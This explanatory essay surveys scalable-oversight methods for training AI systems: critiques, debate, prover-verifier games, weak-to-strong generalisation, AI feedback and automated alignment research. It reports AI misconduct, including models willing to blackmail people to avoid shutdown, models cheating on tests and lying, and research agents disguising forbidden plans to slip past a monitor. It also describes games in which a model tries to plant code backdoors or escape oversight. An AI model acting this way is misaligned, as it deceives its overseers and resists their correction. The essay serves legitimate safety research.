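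The question deliberately covers only cases where training rewards evaluators' mistakes, not those where their judgements merely stop helping. It could include the latter by also counting a result in which the specialists clearly prefer the later work and the panel is evenly split. But with 400 comparisons, the panel could appear evenly split despite a real improvement of several points, so that version would need a much larger panel.

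A yes would also be more informative than a no, because if the panel shares the specialists' blind spots, it will prefer the same flawed work, and training will appear to have helped when it didn't. Planting known errors in some of the work would show how much to trust the panel.

The most likely problem is that nobody will run the study. Developers have the models and the specialists, but little reason to publish evidence that their training makes a product worse. A forecasting site could cancel the question if no study qualifies by the deadline, and ask separately whether anyone will publish one. It could also split the main question into one each for legal advice, business plans and research proposals, since the answers may differ.

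## What could replace unaided human judgement

That forecasting question rules out AI assistance for the specialists, but a developer whose evaluators were struggling would probably provide it. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. With critiques and debate, a person still judges each output. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on flawed labels and relies on it to learn something better from them. With AI feedback, people write the criteria and a model judges each output.

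### Critiques

A critique is a written comment that describes a flaw in an output. Suppose a critic model flags one of the cases cited in the tenant's letter as nonexistent. An evaluator who would never have thought to check can look the case up in a minute. Leike expects critiques to work for code as well, because confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in short summaries. They asked labellers to list every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some labellers also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. To have known flaws to check against, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record what was wrong with each. Labellers found the recorded flaw 27%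 of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The assisted labellers were about as accurate as the unassisted ones. The people who had written the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques as valid, compared with 73% without assistance. But the assisted labellers still missed more than half of the recorded flaws, and most of the extra flaws they found across all the summaries were minor. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task based on comparisons, which is closer to what RLHF needs, but found it harder to work with. Their result is therefore about finding flaws, and an evaluator who finds more flaws may still pick the wrong response.

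OpenAI applied the method to code from real chatbot requests. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, with ordinary RLHF. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

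The trained critic model caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, although they reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. When ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself, raters preferred the critic model's critiques to people's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, so they helped mainly by removing the invented ones.

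McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a substantially lower rating in only 6% of cases. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some contractors may have lowered their rating because the critique sounded confident.

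Leike, who worked on the project, described a more direct test. People judged whether programs were correct without running them, and the researchers already knew the answers from test results. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the error bars were so wide that Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". So although the critic finds more bugs than people do, it hasn't clearly made people better at judging whether code is correct.

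The critic's invented bugs could explain this. Suppose an evaluator working alone approves 90% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a signal $J$ of 0.4. With a critic, the evaluator approves only 20% of wrong programs, but false alarms cut approval of correct ones to 60%. The signal is still 0.4, even though the evaluator catches far more bugs.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements to see whether it wrote better code, because that was too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, and this kind of error did the most damage in the experiments with faulty checkers. The programs they studied were also short, usually a single file.

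A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to fault, but the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly narrow.

### Assistants that check other assistants

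A critique of a large program may itself be too difficult for a person to verify. Demonstrating a bug might take a complicated test, and the test could contain mistakes. Leike proposes giving the evaluator a further assistant to check the test, and he sorts tasks into levels according to how much help people need:

- **Level one:** People can evaluate the work alone, as when they confirm a simple bug report. Ordinary RLHF can train an assistant to do this work.
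- **Level two:** People can evaluate the work with help from a level-one assistant. A whole codebase might belong here, if the assistant finds the bugs and people can confirm them.
- **Level three:** People need an assistant that does level-two work, which they could only have trained with help from a level-one assistant.

The developer can continue in this way as long as no assistant ends up helping to evaluate itself through the others. Leike agreed with a listener that level two alone would achieve a lot. He expects evaluation to get worse at higher levels, and he gave economic policy as an example of work that people may have no good way to judge.

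The main difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to. If a developer treats a level-four task as level three, nobody can catch the assistant's mistakes on it. Leike worried that an AI system might be better than its developers at recognising which tasks they cannot check, and might behave differently on those tasks. He had no method for preventing this.

Leike suggested a way to measure whether assistance works. A researcher takes a real answer, plants a flaw in a copy, and shows each evaluator either the original or the copy. Some evaluators have an assistant and some don't, and the researcher counts how often each group finds the flaw. A listener objected that an assistant might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to avoid.

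### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. They hoped a debater would do best by telling the truth, since an equally capable opponent arguing for another answer could expose a lie to the human judge. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which imitates a bad case of RLHF where the feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

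*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from QuALITY, the same set of reading questions as in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment. Only the debaters could see the story, and a tool showed the judges which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

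| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

By the formula for comparisons, $2p-1$, the human signal was 0.20 when judges saw only the question, 0.56 with a consultant and 0.76 with a debate. If the remaining mistakes were random, a developer would need about 25, 3.2 and 1.7 times as many labels, respectively, as with a perfect judge. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

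The human judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A developer could get cleaner labels by discarding the less confident verdicts, but the discarded questions would tend to be the hard ones, where training is most needed.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to like best. More persuasive consultants made AI judges less accurate, much as Wen and colleagues' policy became better at defending wrong answers. When debaters became more persuasive, however, the judges' accuracy improved, because the added skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. This result matters most for RLHF because, if it also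 held in training, optimising for approval would improve the signal instead of spoiling it.

Some of debate's benefit came from passing information to the judge. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. The debaters' only advantage over the judges in their experiments was in what they had read, whereas future models may reason better than their judges.

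Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested that second kind of advantage on nine tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, a tougher comparison, if only the debaters could see the source text. When everyone had the same information and the debaters were more capable than the judge, debate helped a little or not at all.

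This weakens the case for debate on the tasks where human evaluation is likely to fail. A debater can quote the statute to prove that the tenant's letter gives the wrong legal deadline, but neither debater can quote anything that settles whether the tenant should mention the dated photographs now or save them for court.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, as a chatbot does. Consultants convinced AI judges equally well whether they had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In debates, the judges were a little worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. That tradeoff is useful for RLHF, where approving persuasive mistakes does the most harm.

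The researchers remain optimistic, partly because their AI judges had probably been trained far more in answering questions than in judging debates. People might be better judges. However, Kenton and colleagues note that in early experiments with human debaters, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. A 2023 study with strong human debaters did find a benefit. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in that study's consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

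Theorists have tried to prove when debate should work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two results by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In 2024 they proved guarantees for a form of debate designed to be efficient. In 2025 they worked out conditions under which a recursive form stays reliable despite "obfuscated arguments", long chains of reasoning that contain a mistake the honest debater can't locate.

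These proofs show that debate can work in principle, but they don't establish that a dispute over legal tactics meets their conditions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the guarantees apply only once training has converged, and their experiments did not train the debaters. The guarantees also don't carry over to someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the formal results, including a 2026 analysis of protocols with only one AI system, give the person a different role.

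### Training models to write checkable answers

A developer can also train the model itself to write answers that people find easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this with school mathematics. Leike, who described the experiment that July, explained that it trains three models together:

- An honest prover tries to solve the problem correctly and convince the verifier.
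- A sneaky prover tries to write a wrong solution that convinces the verifier.
- A small verifier tries to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Unlike debaters, the provers never answer each other. The verifier sees a solution from one of them without knowing which.

The researchers then asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. When training rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate as training went on. Similarly, in Wen and colleagues' control run, rewarding correctness produced arguments that often left evaluators unsure. When training used the game, people became more accurate and faster. Leike found this surprising because the provers had learned to convince a small model rather than a person.

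The solutions became clearer, but the honest prover ended up far less capable than Leike thought it could have been. He blamed the set-up, which made the model do its thinking in the same text that the verifier had to check. A model could instead think privately and then write a clear solution, but his team had not tried that. Reasoning models already separate their working from their answer, so the idea should now be easier to test.

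The larger obstacle is that the game needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which prover is being honest. To get checkable advice on tactics, a developer would have to train the model on mathematics and hope that it also learned to write checkable answers about tactics. A trial of 45 seconds per school problem is also very different from a lawyer spending an afternoon on a court filing.

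### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation rests on the idea that a strong model may already be able to do a task before anyone gives it labels, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. In the main test of this idea, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling for the student's performance.

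They measured success as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 84% has recovered $14/20$, or 70%, of the gap, and one that scores 72% has recovered 10%. A recovery of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

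A student model can outperform its supervisor because random mistakes are hard to learn. If the supervisor mislabels a random tenth of the examples, the simplest rule that fits most of the labels may still be the right one. Systematic mistakes are easier to copy, so an evaluator who always prefers assertive letters teaches the student to prefer them too. A stronger student may learn that preference more precisely.

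Leike cited these experiments in 2024 as evidence that RLHF will not scale, because students clearly beat their supervisors on ordinary language tasks but barely did so on reward modelling. The gains on language tasks held even for students pretrained with up to 10,000 times as much compute as their supervisors. On reward modelling, larger students scored hardly any better than smaller ones. A possible reason is that large models already represent some things clearly, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, but represent less clearly which response an evaluator would choose.

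The poor result is more relevant to RLHF, which depends on reward modelling. The favourable results are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether a statement is true. But nobody can calculate the PGR on a task without correct labels, since both the scores and the ceiling depend on them. A developer would have to measure it on a task that people can check and assume that harder tasks behave similarly.

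Leike described an extreme version of this approach, in which a developer collects ordinary human feedback on tasks that people can judge and hopes that the model understands what people want well enough to apply that understanding to tasks they can't judge. He had been sceptical of this but thought researchers should test it.

Leike also argued that bringing out a model's full ability would help against deception, because developers use models as reward models and monitors, and a monitor working at full ability is harder to fool. This argument depends on bad behaviour being easier to detect than to produce. He accepted that a model might behave well on almost every task and wait for a rare chance to misbehave.

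### AI feedback from written criteria

In AI feedback, a model judges outputs against human-written instructions. These may be general principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), or a rubric that lists what a good answer to a particular task must contain. A developer can then score millions of outputs without paying people to judge each one.

People still have to choose the criteria, decide which matters more when two conflict, and check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. For the tenant's letter, a rubric might require a correct deadline and real citations, but someone has to know enough law to add a requirement about evidence. If they leave it out, the judge applies the same incomplete rubric to every letter, so the error is systematic. The judge's instructions can also distort its verdicts in less obvious ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI judge rewarded inappropriate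 agreement more after its instructions stressed empathy and supportiveness.

AI judges also miss things that no one has told them to look for. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to 500 difficult requests and made four flawed versions of each, every one with a different kind of error, such as swapping a cause with its effect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash revised each of the 2,000 flawed answers twice, once with simulated user feedback that explained the error and once without. It fixed the error 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% without.

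In 205 cases, the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the one made without feedback did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, compared the two revisions and preferred the one that fixed the error in only 54.6% of these cases. In the rest, it chose the other revision or declared a tie. One reason was that it favored stylistic changes, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Revisions made with feedback contained more substantive corrections.

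The judge did even worse on feedback from real conversations, where it preferred the corrected answer in 34% of the cases that should have been clear. That figure is much less reliable. The researchers used a model to decide which revisions had solved the user's problem, and its agreement with a person's decisions was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

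Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models judge badly where they also revise badly, so they had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions by a smaller model. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% on errors it could fix only with feedback. If a developer trains a policy against a judge of similar ability, the judge is therefore likely to miss the same errors the policy misses. The study involved no training, so this is a prediction, though the researchers expect it to hold.

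The same study shows why planted errors can make an evaluator look better than it is. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original more than 96% of the time. Many of the errors were easy, which explains part of the difference, but the pairs also lacked the variations in wording, layout and length that can distract a judge when it compares real responses. A test like Leike's, which shows the evaluator only one version, is harder and probably closer to real evaluation.

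User feedback could still help AI judges. The model that judged whether a revision had worked was told what the error was, and its decisions on planted errors matched people's well. A developer could give the judge users' complaints in the same way, though this wouldn't help with errors that users never notice.

### A scaling law for oversight

An oversight method may work when the model is slightly stronger than its overseer but fail when it is much stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success depends on that gap. They set AI models against each other in four games, each with a "Guard" that tries to oversee and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat the oversight.

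They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Players with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. It also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a rough measure of overall ability. Engels and colleagues estimated how quickly the two game ratings rise with the general one. They expect a game rating to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with the general rating, and level off once the model has mastered the game.

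The table shows their estimates for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the Guard's, with the Guard free to use intermediate models where that helps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
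| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher score isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in Debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. A judge who is right 51.7% of the time provides a signal of only 0.034 (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones). Even if all the mistakes were random, a developer would need nearly 900 times as many labels as with a perfect judge.

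The estimates also depend on extending the fitted lines. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely won more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so a 10% success rate for the Guard seems to require models beyond the range the researchers tested.

### How much a chain of overseers helps

With intermediate models, a trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for a stronger one. This is close to Leike's levels, and every link has to hold. If both game ratings rise one for one with general ability, the chance that a chain of $n$ links succeeds is

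$$P = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

Here $g$ is the total gap in general rating, and $A$ is the Guard's advantage in the game when both players are equally capable. A longer chain makes each gap smaller but adds another chance to fail. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points.

| Guard's head start | One link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
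| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

At this gap, the head start matters far more than the number of links. Chains help more when the gap is larger and the game favours the Guard. With a gap of 800 points and a head start of 400, using four links instead of one raises the chance of success from 9% to 33%. When the game doesn't favour the Guard, adding links lowers the chance of success, as Engels and colleagues also found.

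The formula also suggests how far a method could move the breakdown point. With a single link, the Guard's chance falls to 50% when the gap equals the head start, so a method that adds 100 points to the head start lets the same overseer cope with a model 100 points stronger. This only postpones the failure, because the model keeps improving.

Oversight could last longer if greater ability gave the Houdini no further advantage. As ability increased, ratings stayed roughly flat for debaters in the main test and for Houdinis in Wargames, while Guards' ratings rose. If that pattern held, a judge of fixed ability would stay about as accurate however strong the debaters became, but this would help little if the judge's accuracy was near chance to begin with.

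Backdoor Code showed the opposite pattern, with Houdinis improving faster than Guards. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked but were no better at hiding their changes, so their advantage might level off once nearly all models can produce a working backdoor.

These games test a narrower skill than RLHF requires. A Guard has to stop or detect an opponent instructed to cheat, while an RLHF evaluator also has to tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Nobody has rated human evaluators on this scale, and Engels and colleagues list RLHF among the settings that still need testing. The direction of each method's effect is therefore clearer than its size.

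| Method | What people must still be able to do | Likely effect on the breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Tell a real flaw from an invented one | Later where flaws are easy to confirm, though the gain in accuracy is unproven |
| Debate | Judge which side has the better evidence | Later where debaters can quote sources, with little change where the judge lacks the skill |
| Prover–verifier training | Follow a solution written to be checked | Later in simple mathematics, unknown elsewhere |
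| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Avoid mistakes that the student will copy | Later on some language tasks, hardly at all for reward modelling |
| AI feedback | Write the criteria and notice what they omit | Later where a rubric can capture quality, but the judge may share the policy's blind spots |

A developer could combine several of these methods, for instance by giving a critic to the judge of a debate. Combining them helps more if they fail on different outputs. If each of two independent checks misses a fifth of the errors, together they miss only one in 25. If the critic, the debaters and the AI judge are all versions of the same model, they may miss many of the same errors, and the second check would then add much less. The formula for chains also assumes that the links are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between links could make the errors compound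 or partly cancel.

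## Whether the replacements will be ready in time

A method that moves the breakdown point in an experiment helps a developer only if it also works on the developer's hardest tasks and arrives before the evaluators fail. For a given kind of task, a replacement for unaided human judgement is *ready* when three conditions hold:

- Researchers have shown that it works on tasks that people can't check by themselves.
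- Developers use it in training their most capable models.
- Both happened before models passed the breakdown point for that kind of task.

Testing a method requires knowing the right answers, which seems to make the first condition impossible to meet. Researchers can get around this by testing the method with non-experts, as before, or by using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Passing such a test shows that a method can help evaluators who know less than the experts. Researchers can still only guess whether it would also help experts evaluate work beyond their own abilities.

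Where hurried crowdworkers check facts or outsiders grade specialist science, the deadline has probably gone already. For long-term strategy, nobody knows when it is.

### What developers use now

Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward modelling, and the rate of this kind of behaviour has been roughly zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least some of Anthropic's training signal therefore no longer comes from people comparing outputs.

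Anthropic measures its models' alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI agent puts the model in an awkward scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate AI judge then grades the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025.

Auditing has since had a serious failure. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the misalignment behind several cybersecurity incidents, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of anything so severe. The company has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An audit can find only what the auditing agent provokes and the judge recognises, so it has the same weakness as a human evaluator with a checklist.

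People still do much of the work. Leike writes that his team relies on reading and understanding outputs to make synthetic data, study transcripts and judge progress, although Claude now does most of the transcript reading. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people also set the research targets, decide whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and combine the evidence into a judgement that a model is safe. They note that this last step can even take the form of a staff survey, citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card.

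Most methods with a research literature haven't got this far, at least in public. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that repairs safety faults by further training, but presents it as research. The table applies the first two conditions.

| Method | Use in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated training data and rewards | In production at Anthropic | Evidence that it works where people can't judge the results |
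| Automated auditing | In production, mostly as a test before release | It missed severe misalignment |
| AI monitoring of what models do | In production at OpenAI and Anthropic | It looks for misconduct, not poor advice |
| Critiques | OpenAI tried them on ChatGPT's training data in 2024; current use is unclear | Proof that they make verdicts more accurate |
| Debate and prover–verifier training | Research | A gain where the judge lacks skill rather than information |
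| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Research | A gain on reward modelling |
| AI agents that do alignment research | Research, with one trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8 | Success on anything without a measurable target |

No method in the table meets both conditions for a hard-to-check task. Ryan Greenblatt said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped. The shortfall may therefore be partly due to too little effort, which developers could correct.

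### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

Leike's essay makes the best case that this might not matter much. In early 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied, and he wrote an internal memo about his worries. By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly, because fairly simple interventions had worked. But he also thought alignment was still "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like optimising against a test that the developer can't look at and doesn't fully trust.

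To prepare for that, his team focused its scalable oversight research on hard tasks without clear criteria for a good part of 2025, but it hadn't "really made much progress". The team doesn't know why. Its best guess is that the tasks for which it had correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning couldn't help.

Leike's solution is to set an easier goal. Aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but developers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it to do the work better than they would. They could follow what the model did because alignment research is their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of the same ability can too.

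Leike thinks such a model is in sight. Claude already writes nearly all of the team's research code and runs standard experiments mostly by itself, and since Claude 3.7 Sonnet it has passed the team's brainstorming interview for job candidates. Several kinds of alignment research also have a metric to improve, such as the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. For work that depends on research taste, Leike would collect examples of good taste to train on, or let models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results several times.

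The claim that people will be able to follow the work is the weak step in this argument. Someone can read every line of a research report and still not know whether its conclusion is right, as Feldman and Karbasi discovered with false proofs in their own specialty. The human-level stage is also brief and probably uneven. A model that matches its developers on average may be far better than they are at statistics and worse at noticing a badly chosen experiment. Leike himself warns that automated research could speed up capabilities and leave little time.

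### Why automated research might mislead its readers

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues responded to plans of this kind. They argue that even if the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), they could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment that leads people to deploy a dangerous model. Such an assessment estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming.

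They start from the premise that important parts of alignment research are hard to check. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do great harm, so they measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and must then judge what the results imply. Leike agrees that people can't yet train models reliably on such judgements, but he thinks less depends on them and says that taste-based decisions take up very little of his team's time. Time spent is a poor guide to their importance, though, because a quick decision to use the wrong measure could spoil a year's work.

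Bowkis and colleagues then argue that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because rewarding a model for research that people approve of leaves the errors that people miss. The best reply is that developers can instead reward a research agent for correctly predicting how experiments turn out. When Chandna and colleagues gave a model the information it needed, it mostly learned to answer correctly instead of arguing better for wrong answers. This reply is persuasive for experiments that produce results within hours, but it doesn't help with the final judgement about what the results imply, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the trouble.

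Another of their reasons is that AI mistakes don't look human. Their example is an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. But if people and models make different mistakes, a mixed team should catch more than either would alone, and once somebody has noticed the file name, a simple check can prevent it from happening again. Unfamiliar mistakes are therefore a good reason to expect surprises early on but, provided that somebody notices them, a weaker reason to expect them to persist.

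Correlated evidence is the hardest of their points to answer. Suppose a safety assessment rests on ten reassuring papers, the odds that the model is scheming start out even, and each paper is twice as likely to be reassuring if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose there is a probability $q$ that all ten share a false assumption, in which case they would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. The odds become

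$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,2^{-10}}.$$

In this invented example, if $q$ is 10%, the odds are about 9.9 to 1 and the risk is 9% instead of 0.1%. More papers that share the assumption hardly help, because the odds can never exceed $1/q$, so only work that doesn't share it can lower the risk much further.

Repeating a result many times with the same model, as Leike suggests, would therefore remove chance errors but leave the shared ones. A better reply is that human researchers also share assumptions, and science has coped through variety. Developers could have rival companies' models and independent human groups attack the same conclusion. A comment under Leike's essay says this might not be enough, because AI research involves small judgements throughout, from what to plot to which pattern to mention, and reviewers can't check them separately. Models from different companies also learn from much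 of the same text, and nobody seems to have measured how far their research errors overlap.

Finally, Bowkis and colleagues note that a solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. Leike answers that a human-level researcher wouldn't need such arguments, and a cautious developer could refuse to act on any argument its staff don't understand. That rule is simple and sound, but a developer that follows it will fall behind if a rival accepts such arguments, and will have to stop if every workable solution depends on them. As a partial remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers for people to read. Researchers would score the first agent on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those papers.

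All of this rests on their claim that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes. In most sciences, later work exposes an error, but an overconfident safety assessment could cause harm before anyone finds the mistake. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer roughly the opposite, that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and still be fine. So far he has been right. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, and Anthropic improved its audits after the security incidents. But both failures were visible and did limited harm, and the next one may be harder to detect or do more damage.

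### Claude as an alignment researcher

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most direct test of Leike's plan so far. Anthropic published it in August, four months after a forerunner in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train one of ten faults out of small open models: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

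For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

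Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed, so raising a model from 0.40 to 0.85 scored 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if a method leaves any one benchmark unimproved. Methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities were disqualified.

It worked for all ten faults. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

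For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the faults, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

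Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was very uneven. The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. In Anthropic's summary of the deception results, Claude closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's single attempts. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap. Chen and colleagues read the result as a case for dividing the labour, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

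They also monitored the agents for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, they tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to mention cheating in its written reasoning.

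Another trial more closely resembled training a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data to fix all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same audit and could keep the best of more than 50 attempts. An audit of this general type also failed to predict the misbehaviour behind the security incidents.

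A benchmark decided every result in Chen and colleagues' study, which is what matters most for the question of readiness. They chose the task partly for this reason, citing Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks where flawed human judgement would decide. The study therefore can't refute the paper's argument, and doesn't claim to. Its title has also become more modest. It now includes the word "well-characterized", which was absent when TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) reported it as "Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures".

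Someone still has to notice a new fault and build several good benchmarks for it, because when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Nobody has a set of benchmarks for bad advice on a merger. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would go through.

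### Oversight research against capabilities

No common scale measures the two kinds of progress, but the available evidence suggests that capabilities are ahead and that the gap is widening. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed applies to "well specified tasks", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Leike's team reported almost no progress over much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria.

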